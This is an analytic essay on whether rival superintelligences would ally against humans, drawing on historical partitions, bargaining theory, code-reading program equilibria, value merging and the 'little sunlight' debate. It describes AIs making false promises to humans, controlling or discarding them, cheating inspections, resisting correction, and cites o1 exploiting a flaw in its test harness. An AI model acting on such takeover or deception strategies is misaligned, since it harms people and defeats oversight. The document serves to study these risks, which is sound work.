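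- Developers can retrain or switch off a rival AI while it still runs on machines they control, and their records may show what it has been doing.

The advantages humans offer as allies will not last if AIs find substitutes. Robots could take over the physical work, and AIs could design and run their own data centres. Legal standing is valuable to an AI only while courts and police can enforce it. Developers can no longer switch off a rival once it has copied itself to machines they cannot reach. Some advantages would probably last longer than others, since building a chip factory takes years, while software can be copied quickly.

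An AI might also get humans' help without giving them anything in return. Kokotajlo expects rival AIs to win human support with very persuasive false promises, then discard their supporters once the AIs settle their conflict. Cannell thought it would probably make more sense for an AI to take control of humans than to kill them. People under an AI's control could be useful to it without having any say in what they received.

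In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Hanson accepted that AIs could become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. Kokotajlo had mentioned how people ganged up on horses. Hanson replied that horses did not build humans, bring them into a horse society or put each one to work for a particular horse.

Kokotajlo responded with a story in which European explorers in 1500 reach Atlantis, an imaginary island with the technology of ancient Greece. High cliffs surround the island, so nobody can land without the Atlanteans' permission. Their religion lets them use European technology but forbids them to understand it. They hire more and more Europeans, first as servants and craftsmen and later as managers and researchers. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them 100 to 1 and run almost the whole economy.

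Kokotajlo thinks it would be very surprising if the Atlanteans were still in charge, even though the Europeans had come to work for them. The religious rule is meant to represent humans' inability to keep up with AIs. The story assumes the Europeans would eventually act together against the Atlanteans, which Hanson doubted. But it shows how the Atlanteans could gradually lose their bargaining power. Their control over who could land was very valuable in 1500 but worth little by 1800, because the Europeans were already there.

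### Four historical cases

Strong states have sometimes combined against a weaker one. At other times, the weaker state has survived because the strong ones needed it or distrusted each other. We can't tell from four cases which outcome is more common, but they can help us understand why one happens rather than the other.

Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, but they divided Poland-Lithuania among themselves in 1772, 1793 and 1795, though Austria took no part in 1793. Russia's victories over the Ottoman Empire had alarmed Austria, and Frederick II of Prussia promoted the first partition partly as a way for all three to gain territory without a wider war. They could preserve the balance of power among them by taking land from a fourth country.

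Poland tried to escape by signing a defensive alliance with its neighbour Prussia in 1790, but when Russia invaded two years later, Prussia refused to help. Prussia wanted the cities of Danzig and Thorn, which Poland would not give up. It got both cities and much more Polish land by joining Russia in the partition of 1793. Russia could win Prussia's support by offering it more of Poland than Poland would.

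Humans could be in the same position if one AI offered another a share of what humans own. But the three empires wanted Polish taxpayers and soldiers, so they had a reason to keep people alive, and the Poles got their state back in 1918, after all three empires collapsed. AIs that had no use for people might not leave anyone alive to recover what was lost.

Representatives of fourteen states met at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 to agree on rules for trade and for new claims to territory on the African coast. No African government took part. European governments settled most of Africa's colonial borders later, often in treaties between two of them. They remained rivals, and Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898. But by 1914 Europeans controlled almost the whole continent. Kokotajlo used this division of territory as an example of how rivals can cooperate at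 the expense of others while still fighting one another.

Conquest was relatively cheap for the Europeans, and there was enough land for several of them to gain without fighting each other. African rulers often allied with Europeans in local wars, but they could seldom offer one European state enough to make it fight another. Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, did better. He bought weapons from competing European powers and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. He benefited from European rivalry, but he also had an army that could use the weapons.

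The European governments had embassies, a long history of treaties and a shared belief in their own superiority. Superintelligences might have none of these, so we can't assume they would divide territory as easily. But they might have better ways of making agreements than nineteenth-century diplomats did.

Siam, now Thailand, lay between British territory in Burma and Malaya and French territory in Indochina. In 1893 French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok, and France took Siam's territory east of the Mekong. Siam had hoped for British support, but Britain did not fight for it. In 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into central Siam without the other's consent, because each preferred an independent country there to having the other on its border. Siam gave up more land to both by 1909, but it kept its independence, and its government's reforms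 gave them fewer excuses to intervene.

Siam survived partly because its neighbours, Britain and France, made an agreement with each other without including Siam, so Britain was not acting as its ally. Humans might likewise survive as a buffer if two AIs would each rather leave some resources to humans than let the other have them. But Britain and France wanted a buffer to keep their armies apart, and AIs that share networks and data centres may have no border where one would be useful. Even if they wanted one, they could leave an area empty or put a simple machine in charge of it.

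**Tlaxcala** was an independent state in central Mexico, surrounded by the Aztec Empire, when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards at first and then allied with them. They sheltered Cortés's army after it fled the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520. In 1521, they and other local peoples supplied tens of thousands of troops, who besieged and captured the city alongside fewer than a thousand Spaniards.

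Cortés could not have won without local allies, so Tlaxcala had much to offer. In return for its help, it kept its own local government under Spanish rule and received privileges that most other communities did not. But it had helped Spain rule the whole region, and Spain needed it less as more Spaniards arrived. European diseases also killed most of the population over the following century, whichever side people had supported.

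Cortés resembles an AI that has superior technology but few resources and needs human help. His main opponent, though, was a Mexican state, not a rival European force, so the case is closer to an AI helping one group of humans defeat another than to humans choosing between two AIs. The Tlaxcalans could also send representatives to the Spanish king to defend their privileges, and he had reasons to reward their loyalty. If humans helped an AI defeat all its rivals, no higher authority could make it keep its promises.

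## Whether AIs could make agreements that humans cannot join

AIs would also have no higher authority, such as a court, to make them keep their promises to one another. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore depends on superintelligences having some other way to be sure of each other's promises, and on humans being unable to use it. The AIs would not need common values for that method to work.

### Why agreements fail

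Enemies can usually find a deal that both prefer to war, because war destroys things they could have shared. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this idea to AIs and humans, building on the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 explanation of why wars happen anyway. In the model, A and B divide a pot of resources worth 1. War destroys a fraction d of the pot, and A wins with probability p, so war is worth p(1−d) to A and (1−p)(1−d) to B. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from war. Both should then prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 per cent.

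The AIs may fail to agree on a split if they disagree about who would win a war. Suppose each thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects to get 56 per cent of the total from a war, and no split can give both of them that much. (This example and the later calculations in this section are illustrations.) They could compare their forces to work out who would win, but each has a reason to bluff, since a side that admits to being weak will get worse terms.

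Goldstein expects AIs and humans to be especially bad at agreeing about who would win a war between them. Nobody has ever fought such a war, and you can't infer an AI's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. AIs and humans might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Some humans may never believe that an AI could be anything other than a docile servant, and if they put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent, they would have little reason to negotiate.

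Two AIs would have no record of past wars with each other either. But Goldstein suggests that humans could make war less likely by designing AIs that analyse information as humans do. By the same reasoning, two AIs with similar training should agree more easily on the likely winner of a war than an AI and a human would.

Two sides that agree on their chances of winning a war can still fight one if those chances are about to change. Suppose an AI has a 10 per cent chance of defeating humans this year and will have a 90 per cent chance next year. Each year the two sides divide a pot worth 1. Whoever wins a war this year gets both pots, less the 20 per cent that the war destroys. War this year is then worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humans and 0.16 to the AI.

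Both would do better if humans took all of this year's pot and half of next year's, which would be worth 1.5 to humans and 0.5 to the AI. But next year the AI could expect 0.72 from a war, so it would have no reason to settle for 0.5, and humans could keep at most 0.28. Humans would therefore do better to attack now, even if the AI offered them all of this year's pot.

This is a commitment problem, because the AI would gain from binding its future self but can't do it. Two AIs growing at different speeds would have the same problem with each other. Goldstein adds that some bargains themselves change the balance of power. For example, an AI that lets humans install an off switch weakens its position in the next round of bargaining.

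Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power, because he thinks bargaining models don't apply when one side is vastly stronger. So his reasons to expect war apply to AIs and humans only while humans can still resist. They would apply for longer between superintelligences of similar strength, unless the superintelligences found a way to commit themselves to an agreement.

### Programs that read each other's code

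Suppose two AIs, A and B, have agreed to keep the peace. Each must decide once, without seeing the other's choice, whether to keep the agreement (cooperate) or break it (defect). The table shows their payoffs, with A's first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets 1 more by defecting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. This is called the prisoner's dilemma.

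Now suppose each AI hands in a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. In 2004, the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by handing in a different one. His example program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies of this program, which researchers call CliqueBot, cooperate and get 2 each. If B hands in anything else, A's CliqueBot defects and B gets 1 at most, so B has no reason to switch.

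CliqueBot takes no account of what the other program would do, so two CliqueBots will defect against each other if one programmer adds a single comment to the code. A more sensible program might simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that avoids this by cooperating without simulating its opponent in a small fraction of cases, say 5 per cent. The chain of simulations then ends after 20 levels on average, when one program cooperates without simulating and the others copy it. But the program also cooperates 5 per cent of the time with an opponent that always defects.

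*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2014) presents another solution, a program called FairBot that searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and otherwise defects. As long as its rules of proof are sound, it will never cooperate with a program that defects against it.

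When two FairBots meet, each is looking for a proof about the other, and it might seem that neither can get started. Barasz and colleagues show that they cooperate:

1. Let M be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. We can see from their code that if M has a proof, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and will cooperate too. So if M has a proof, M is true.
3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that a system of proof that can establish "if M has a proof, M is true" can also prove M.
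4. M therefore has a proof, and both FairBots cooperate.

Two FairBots can do this even if their programmers used different languages or somewhat different rules of proof. A real program could not search forever, but the result also holds for a FairBot that checks proofs only up to a certain length, if that limit is high enough.

Small changes to the program can change whether it cooperates, though. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a mirror image of FairBot that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, although their rule sounds friendlier than FairBot's. The argument is the same as for two FairBots, with cooperation and defection swapped. When one of them meets a FairBot with the same limit on the length of proofs, it cooperates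 and FairBot defects.

FairBot cooperates even with programs that would have cooperated anyway, so it gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copies, but defects against programs that cooperate unconditionally.

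This seems unkind, and Barasz and colleagues defend it with the example of a cold. If you go out while you have a cold, you may infect your friends. You don't owe the virus anything for not mutating to make you sicker, because it would have done the same whatever you did. They add that if the virus could predict your behaviour and mutate accordingly, you might well negotiate with it. By this standard, humans would count as partners for a superintelligence only if their behaviour depended on what the superintelligence was really going to do.

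### Checking systems that nobody can read

Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results mean that intelligent agents will cooperate in real prisoner's dilemmas, and answer "no, not yet". Their results assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code, and the proofs might take far too long to find. Neural networks make the problem worse, because nobody knows how to prove much about what a set of weights will do. This is one reason Christiano expects the first AIs that cooperate to judge each other by their behaviour.

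Duclaux and colleagues study this situation by giving each program only partial information about its opponent. They show that the information is useless if both players can cheat undetectably, meaning that each can always find a program that acts differently but looks the same to the other side. For example, if B can test A's program only on certain inputs, A can submit a program that behaves well on those and cheats on all the others. When both players can do this, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are those of the ordinary game, so in the prisoner's dilemma both sides defect.

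When B can detect some cheating, whether A gains by cooperating depends on how accurate B is. In the table, cooperating lowers A's payoff by 1 whatever B does, and B's cooperation raises it by 2. So A gains by cooperating only if this raises the probability that B cooperates by more than a half. Suppose B inspects A, cooperates if it expects A to cooperate, and is right a fraction a of the time. B then cooperates with probability a if A is honest and 1−a if A is cheating. The difference, 2a−1, is more than a half only if B is right more than 75 per cent of the time. If A had more to gain by cheating, B would have to be right more often.

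In experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that more transparency increased both the cooperation that programs could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as successful programs replaced unsuccessful ones. So AIs that could partly understand each other might be able to make some agreements before they could prove anything.

They might also avoid the problem by keeping their weights private. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes games in which players submit programs that act for them, and only the programs have to be readable. Two AIs could put their steel under the control of a short program that divides it between them. This would work only if neither AI could override the program later, for instance by taking the steel by force.

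But humans can read short programs too. If superintelligences made their agreements with such programs, humans could check the terms, and premise 3, that humans cannot join, would look weak. Humans would be at a disadvantage only in agreements that depended on understanding a superintelligence itself, or on judging whether a short program controlled what it was said to control.

### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

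In the 2022 exchange with Cannell, Yudkowsky suggested that the AIs could cooperate without exchanging code. Each could simulate a range of minds that the others might have, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. This relies on logical decision theory, a family of theories on which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every process that reasons as it does.

Suppose two copies of an AI play the prisoner's dilemma in separate rooms. Under the more traditional causal decision theory, each copy reasons that its choice can't affect the other's, so it should defect. Under logical decision theory, each copy reasons that the same weights in the same situation will produce the same choice. Its payoff will be 2 if both cooperate or 1 if both defect, so it cooperates. Barasz and colleagues quote an older version of this argument, in which two good students given the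 same arithmetic problem will arrive at the same answer.

If A is less sure that B is like it, A should still cooperate if doing so raises B's chance of cooperating by more than a half. Suppose B uses the same reasoning as A with probability s, and otherwise decides in some unrelated way. On logical decision theory, A's cooperation raises the probability of B's by s, so A should cooperate if s is more than a half.

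Suppose a human has to decide whether to trust a superintelligence. If the human can't tell AIs that keep their promises from AIs that don't, the human must trust both kinds or neither. An AI then gains nothing by keeping its promise, because doing so doesn't make the human more likely to cooperate. This is why Yudkowsky thinks humans can't take part in such agreements. He adds that if humans did understand superintelligences well enough, they wouldn't need to play several of them off against each other. They could negotiate with one, or build one that they knew would cooperate.

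The argument that humans would be excluded is stronger than the argument that all the AIs would be included. According to *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying*, better reasoners should become more alike, because for any goal and situation there is one best thing to do. But two chess programs can both be far better than any human and still choose different moves in the same position. Superintelligences could also agree about every fact yet use different rules for deciding how much to demand from each other. And if one AI is much stronger than another, their situations differ, so the same reasoning may lead them to act differently.

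Barasz and colleagues call it controversial, to say the least, that knowing another agent has a similar mind is enough to justify cooperating with it. An AI that came out of training using causal decision theory would defect, and other AIs that recognised this would defect against it. Some of the twenty superintelligences might therefore be outside the coalition along with humans.

### Deals in which the AI pays first

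A superintelligence that could model other AIs could probably model humans too. Humans could not model it in return, but some deals require only one side to trust the other. Suppose an AI gives humans a cure for a disease, and they then decide whether to supply the electricity they promised in exchange. Humans don't have to trust the AI, because they can test the cure before they supply the electricity. The AI only has to predict whether they will keep their word. With the payoffs in the table, going first is worth 2 to the AI if they do and 0 if they don't, while no deal is worth 1. The AI should therefore go first if it thinks humans are more likely than not to keep their word.

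This works for anything that an AI can deliver in advance and humans can check. But humans most need a superintelligence to keep leaving them alone, which it can't deliver in advance. Once humans hand over the last thing an AI wants from them, they are relying on its future restraint, like the people in the earlier example who expect the AI to be stronger next year.

So premise 3 is too strong. Humans can join agreements in which they move last, but they would probably have trouble with agreements that require a superintelligence to keep its word once it no longer needs them.

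### Choosing between possible agreements

AIs that can commit themselves still have to decide what to commit to. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* cites a general result that program equilibria can produce any possible payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the other can force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that means more than 1 each. Suppose B's program always cooperates and A's defects 40 per cent of the time, but each always defects if the other player submits a different program. A then gets 2.4 on average and B gets 1.2. B has no reason to switch programs, because it would then get at most 1.

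B would prefer an equilibrium in which the roles were reversed, so each AI might try to get the better deal by committing itself early. If A and B each submit a program that will fight unless it gets 60 per cent of the universe, both commitments are credible and the result is war. They could both write programs that give way to a stubborn opponent, but then each would have an incentive to write a stubborn program instead.

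Barasz and colleagues leave this problem open. They note that versions of FairBot for more complicated games would turn those games into bargaining problems without solving the bargaining problems. They also find it easier to imagine two agents that can read each other's code agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing how to divide a prize by majority vote. Three parties find this hard because any division leaves some pair able to do better, as the previous section showed, and Yudkowsky's coalition has twenty members.

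People often solve such problems by choosing whatever stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. If you ask people to write down the same positive number without talking to each other, they tend to write 1. Goldstein points out that countries have kept wars limited by relying on focal points such as coastlines and the distinction between nuclear and other weapons. He worries that AIs and humans will lack them, since an AI may have no cities or civilians that humans could agree to spare in return for the AI sparing theirs.

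Two AIs would at least have the same kinds of things to lose, and similar training might lead them to notice the same focal points. An equal split would be an obvious choice for twenty equally strong AIs. But if one AI had twice the computing power of another, it might consider a two-to-one split just as obvious.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, doubt that intelligence alone would let an AI solve this problem. They call an AI solipsistic if its developers built it as though the world would not respond to it, for example by training it on fixed text and measuring its progress with fixed tests. In the paper's hypothetical example, three competing AIs book restaurant tables in San Francisco. To get the best times for their users, the AIs make bookings they may not need, and the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Although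 each system does its job perfectly, together they leave hundreds of people unable to get dinner while tables in fully booked restaurants stand empty.

A superintelligence might have trouble predicting how the others would respond. Trivedi and colleagues argue that its arrival would create a situation nobody has data about, and that the others would change their behaviour in response to being predicted. If they are right, twenty superintelligences that had each developed in isolation might at first be quite bad at dealing with each other, even if they were very good at physics.

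Trivedi and colleagues give a reason to doubt that superintelligences would quickly find the agreement that was best for them, but a mediocre agreement might be enough to shut humans out. They use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a whole society, humans included, settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. A coalition of AIs against humans would be a failure of cooperation in this sense, so their argument is less reassuring for humans than it sounds. They also cite studies in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high without explicit communication, so simple systems can already end up coordinating at other people's expense.

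### Merging values

In *trade or merge?* (2008), the computer engineer Wei Dai compares AIs to companies that want to work together. Companies can trade, which requires them to bargain and enforce contracts, or merge, which requires them to keep managers from pursuing their own interests. Dai thinks merging would suit AIs better. Two AIs would build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer everything they own to it. They would have to check the new AI only once, while building it, and Dai expects this to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. He suggests that any society of AIs might therefore merge into a single agent.

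Merging would solve the problem of shifting power, because once the original AIs have given up their resources, neither can become strong enough to break the deal. The handover would be risky, but they could limit the risk by transferring a little at a time. They would still have to agree on how much weight the merged AI gives to each one's values.

Suppose A wants paperclips, B wants staples, and each one's utility is the square root of the share of the universe devoted to its goal. Their successor gives A's values a weight of w and B's a weight of 1−w. It will choose A's share, x, to maximise w√x + (1−w)√(1−x), which gives x = w²/(w² + (1−w)²).

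| Weight on A's values | A's share of the universe | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 31% | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 0.7 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 94% | 0.97 | 0.24 |

Suppose A would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war for the whole universe. As shown in an earlier section, AIs with these utilities would then have 42 per cent of the universe to argue about. Both would prefer any agreement that gives A's utility a weight between about 0.5 and 0.76 to war. B might propose equal weights as fair. A might reply that its share should match its 70 per cent chance of winning, which requires a weight of about 0.6. A rule by the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over war, would give A about 72 per cent of the universe.

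The AIs also have to agree on a scale before the weights mean anything. Utilities have no natural unit, so if A multiplied all its numbers by ten, a successor with equal weights would care far more about paperclips. And since B doesn't know exactly how strong A is or how willing it is to gamble, A has an incentive to bluff about both. Merging removes the need to enforce an agreement forever, but the AIs still have to negotiate one before they merge.

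The AIs would also have to build a successor that actually has the agreed values. Developers can't reliably build an AI with chosen values today, and AIs that are neural networks may not know how to either. Each AI would have a reason to sabotage the work in its own favour. Dai also considers minds that rewrite themselves to share a combined utility function instead of building a successor. He thinks they might need a trusted third party to check the changes. The process could then stop when only two groups were left, because there would be no third party to check them.

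An AI that had learned to specify and check values could include humans in the merger, but humans would have to trust its account of what it had built. The problem for humans is therefore greatest if AIs learn to verify each other's successors long before humans can.

Hanson compared humans in a world of superior robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they want a country that respects their property. He hoped that the laws robots used to keep the peace among themselves would also protect humans' property. In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai objects that AIs that can merge don't need such laws.

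The other conclusion is that a corrigible AI, which lets humans correct it or switch it off, probably couldn't merge with one that wasn't corrigible, because humans would have to be able to switch off the merged AI. Dai sees this as a disadvantage, since corrigible AIs couldn't join the most efficient partnerships and might lose out to AIs that could. But if most of the powerful AIs were corrigible, this would also make it harder for the rest to merge them into a bloc.

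### Negotiating more often

Thane Ruthenis, who wrote the *common sense case* in 2023, finds these ideas plausible but thinks the argument for an AI coalition doesn't need them. In the essay's story of a tribe and two industrial nations, the nations win because they attend more of the meetings. Each round of negotiation gives those present another chance to protect their interests. Superintelligences could hold thousands of rounds with each other for every one with humans, so the final terms would tend to suit the AIs.

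Ruthenis also points out that a human could offer an AI two more paperclips for good behaviour while a rival AI offered it a star system. That is a better argument, but it is about how much the rival has to offer. A seller with valuable goods doesn't always need to be at every meeting. A shop with fixed prices doesn't haggle, and its customers still pay if they can't get the goods elsewhere.

Dealing with each other more often helps make AIs' promises reliable, because an AI that cheats today can lose the benefits of cooperating tomorrow. Talking more often isn't enough by itself. Europe's governments exchanged telegrams constantly in July 1914 and still went to war. Suppose two AIs play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and both stop cooperating for good if either defects. Each gets 2 in a round where both cooperate and 1 where both defect, and an AI that defects while the other cooperates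 gets 3. After each round, there is a probability r that they will play again. If both always cooperate, each can expect a total of 2/(1−r). An AI that defects at once can expect 3 + r/(1−r), so cooperating is better if r is more than a half.

AIs that traded thousands of times a day would easily meet this condition, without having to read each other's code or reason alike. This version of Ruthenis's argument also fits Christiano's expectation that AIs will judge each other by their behaviour. Humans also deal with AIs repeatedly, so it doesn't exclude them completely, but an AI might lose much less by losing a human's trust than by losing another AI's.

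Trivedi and colleagues warn that repeated dealings support cooperation only when the parties can identify each other, remember who cheated and punish cheaters. They think AI systems often don't meet these conditions, because developers can retrain a system or release it under another name. Even after a year of honest dealings with a rival, an AI could not be sure that the rival's latest version would behave like the earlier ones. If superintelligences controlled their own training, they might solve this by refusing to change, but they would then fall behind rivals that kept improving.

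Reputation also stops deterring betrayal when one AI becomes strong enough to destroy the others, because that AI could take everything and face no later consequences. AIs that relied on reputation alone could trust each other only while none of them was close to that strong.

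## Alliances that include humans

Even if AIs can make agreements that humans cannot join, some might insist on terms that protect humans. The opening case rules this out, but Cannell considered that case unrealistic. He found it hard to imagine that none of twenty different AIs would be even partly aligned, especially early on.

### Partly aligned AIs

In the 2022 exchange, Cannell argued that partly aligned AIs would find one another. If AIs can model each other's thinking well enough to make deals, they can also work out which others share their values. They might show that they care about humans by using zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. Cannell expected the AIs that cared about humans to form one coalition and the rest to form another. Caring about humans would give the first group a lasting reason to work together,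 while the second would cooperate only as long as it was convenient.

He also expected the AIs' mistakes about human values to partly cancel out. Two AIs might both want to preserve humans, but one might want to remove our capacity for pleasure and the other to increase it. The natural compromise is to preserve humans and leave that capacity unchanged.

Suppose each of the twenty AIs has a 10 per cent chance of caring about humans. If these chances are independent, the probability that none cares is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one does. But if the same causes determine whether all twenty care, the chance that at least one does is still only 10 per cent. Developers train AIs in similar ways, so the real chance is probably somewhere in between. Cannell's point about mistakes cancelling out also requires the AIs to make different mistakes.

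His claim that the human-friendly side would be more united is plausible only if its members care a lot about humans. In the earlier model of values as arrows, suppose two AIs each have a similarity of k to human values, and the rest of their values are unrelated to each other. Their similarity to each other is then k². If k is 0.9, their similarity is 0.81, and they want much the same future. If k is 0.3, their similarity is 0.09, and they agree about little except that humans should have some place in the future.

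Another participant in the exchange doubted that such a coalition would help living humans much. He still pictured the twenty AIs killing everyone at once and dividing the universe, though he might now like a small part of what they built. Cannell replied that some designs would not kill us. An AI that wanted humans to have as much power as possible over their own futures would keep us alive, because dead people have no such power, but it might change us in ways we disliked. Cannell did not put much weight on humans staying in charge.

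Both of them may have expected too much of the partly aligned AIs. On average there would be two such AIs among the twenty, and two AIs would probably lose a war against eighteen. But they might be able to avoid a war. If the twenty AIs divided the universe equally, these two would own a tenth of it, and they could offer the others some of their share in return for leaving Earth alone. Humans could then survive under an agreement among all the AIs, if the others didn't ask for too much.

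### The price of sunlight

Some people expect superintelligences to spare humans because Earth is small compared with everything else they could use. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, considers an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach it. Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius, and at Earth's distance, R, the Sun's light covers a sphere of area 4πR². The AI would therefore give up r²/4R² of its energy, which is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or less than half a billionth.

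Yudkowsky compares an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors to Bernard Arnault, a French businessman with a fortune of about $170 billion. If you take the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, the same fraction of Arnault's fortune is $77. He won't send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. Similarly, an AI that does not care about humans gets slightly more of what it wants by closing the gap in its collectors that lets sunlight reach Earth. If it does care, the size of the Solar System hardly matters, because humans need so little energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so all 8 billion of us need about 800 gigawatts in total, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that already reaches Earth.

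The argument assumes at least one superintelligence would want all the sunlight it could get. Yudkowsky expects this because developers make more money from AIs that persist with hard problems. When OpenAI tested o1 on a hacking exercise, the target program failed to start. o1 found a flaw in the testing system, started the program itself and made it output the answer. An AI content with a small solar panel in the woods would count as a failed product, and its developer would build another, so it isn't enough for most superintelligences to be content with so little.

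This is a good reply to people who rely on the size of the Solar System alone. The essay also appeared on the forum LessWrong, as *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, where several commenters objected that it ignored a better argument, Christiano's earlier suggestion that a superintelligence might care about humans a little. Shulman largely agreed with Christiano. Yudkowsky's conclusion applies only to superintelligences that do not care about humans at all.

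An AI might spare humans even if it cared very little about them. Suppose it gives a weight of w to human survival and 1−w to the share of its resources that it can use for other things. It will spare humans if doing so uses less than a fraction w/(1−w) of its resources. Earth receives about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's energy, so an AI that owned all of that energy would let Earth's sunlight through if w were a billionth, but not if w were a trillionth. If it owned 500 similar stars, a trillionth would be enough.

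The answer also depends on what the AI needs. *On eating the Sun*, an essay about using the Sun as raw material for computers, points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth. If an AI wanted to take the Sun apart, leaving a gap for sunlight to reach Earth would not be enough. It would have to leave the Sun whole or light Earth in some other way.

| What the AI would give up | How much that is |
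|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | 0.000000045% of the Sun's output |
| Earth's material | 0.2% of the mass of all the planets |
| Earth's material, if the AI can reach only the four inner planets | 50% of their mass |
| The Sun's material | the vast majority of the mass within four light years |

In the third row, the AI would have to give human survival a weight of more than a third. So slight concern for humans would protect us least at the beginning, when the AI had little besides Earth. A patient AI might compare what it gave up with everything it expected to own later, but even then delay could mean a large loss. As a LessWrong commenter noted, an AI with more energy early on can send probes to more distant stars before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach.

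Sunlight may not be the AIs' biggest loss if they leave humans alone. Humans might build another superintelligence, and if it received an equal share, each of the twenty AIs would lose about 5 per cent of what it had. For each AI, a one in 100 million chance of this would be an expected loss about as large as the loss of sunlight. The AIs could prevent it by supervising humans, but humans would then survive under conditions the AIs set.

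### Caring a little and caring enough

Commenters in the LessWrong discussion also disagreed about how an AI that cared slightly about humans would act. One imagined an AI willing to pay a dollar for a person's survival. Air and a bearable temperature are free while Earth is intact, but providing them would cost more than a dollar once machines are dismantling the planet. Another AI might prefer a world with more happy humans, other things being equal, but have a stronger preference for filling the world with chips that imitate one part of a human brain.

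Another commenter asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its concern to protecting weaker beings wouldn't devote another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer. He thought he might prefer death to the result of such a mixture of desires. Keeping humans alive would take an AI so few resources that it could easily do so for bad reasons as well as good ones.

A more hopeful commenter changed the story about Arnault. In this version, you founded a company that made $77 a year, and he took it over and grew it until it made $170 billion. If you asked him for $77 a year to keep from starving, he would probably agree. Humans would likewise be asking to keep something they already had. This makes the request more sympathetic, but it would persuade only an AI with something like sympathy.

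An AI that cared about people could also offer the other AIs resources in exchange for sparing humans. If it owned a twentieth of the Sun's energy, replacing the sunlight that reaches Earth would take about one part in 110 million of its share. But its concern might make humans useful as hostages, because the other AIs would know it was willing to give much more and could threaten humans to get it.

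### Whether humans could pay

Humans might instead pay for the sunlight themselves. Economists have known since the nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two imaginary countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia trades 30 extra buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania only 45.

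The principle behind this is comparative advantage. Each side should make whatever it can make while giving up the least of the other things it could have made. But the calculation assumes that the Sylvanians go on existing. It doesn't compare trading with them to taking their land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed, and many went to the slaughterhouse.

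A LessWrong critic pointed out that this shows only that trade might not save us. If humans can fight back, an AI would also lose something by killing them, so trade doesn't have to be worth very much to be the better choice. Yudkowsky's defenders replied that a superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone and lose almost nothing. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about how powerful the AI would be, as Cannell and Yudkowsky had when they discussed humans as allies.

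### A legal order for humans and AIs

An AI that did not care about humans and had nothing to buy from them might still respect their property because of its dealings with other AIs, as Hanson hoped. If AIs own things and trade with each other, each relies on the others not to steal from it. An AI that helped rob humans would weaken a rule that protects its own property. It would also learn that its partners are willing to rob those who can't stop them.

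Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose deliberately creating such a legal order by letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They begin with a game that models the situation under present law, where AIs are property. The AIs' payoffs are listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
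| AIs leave humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

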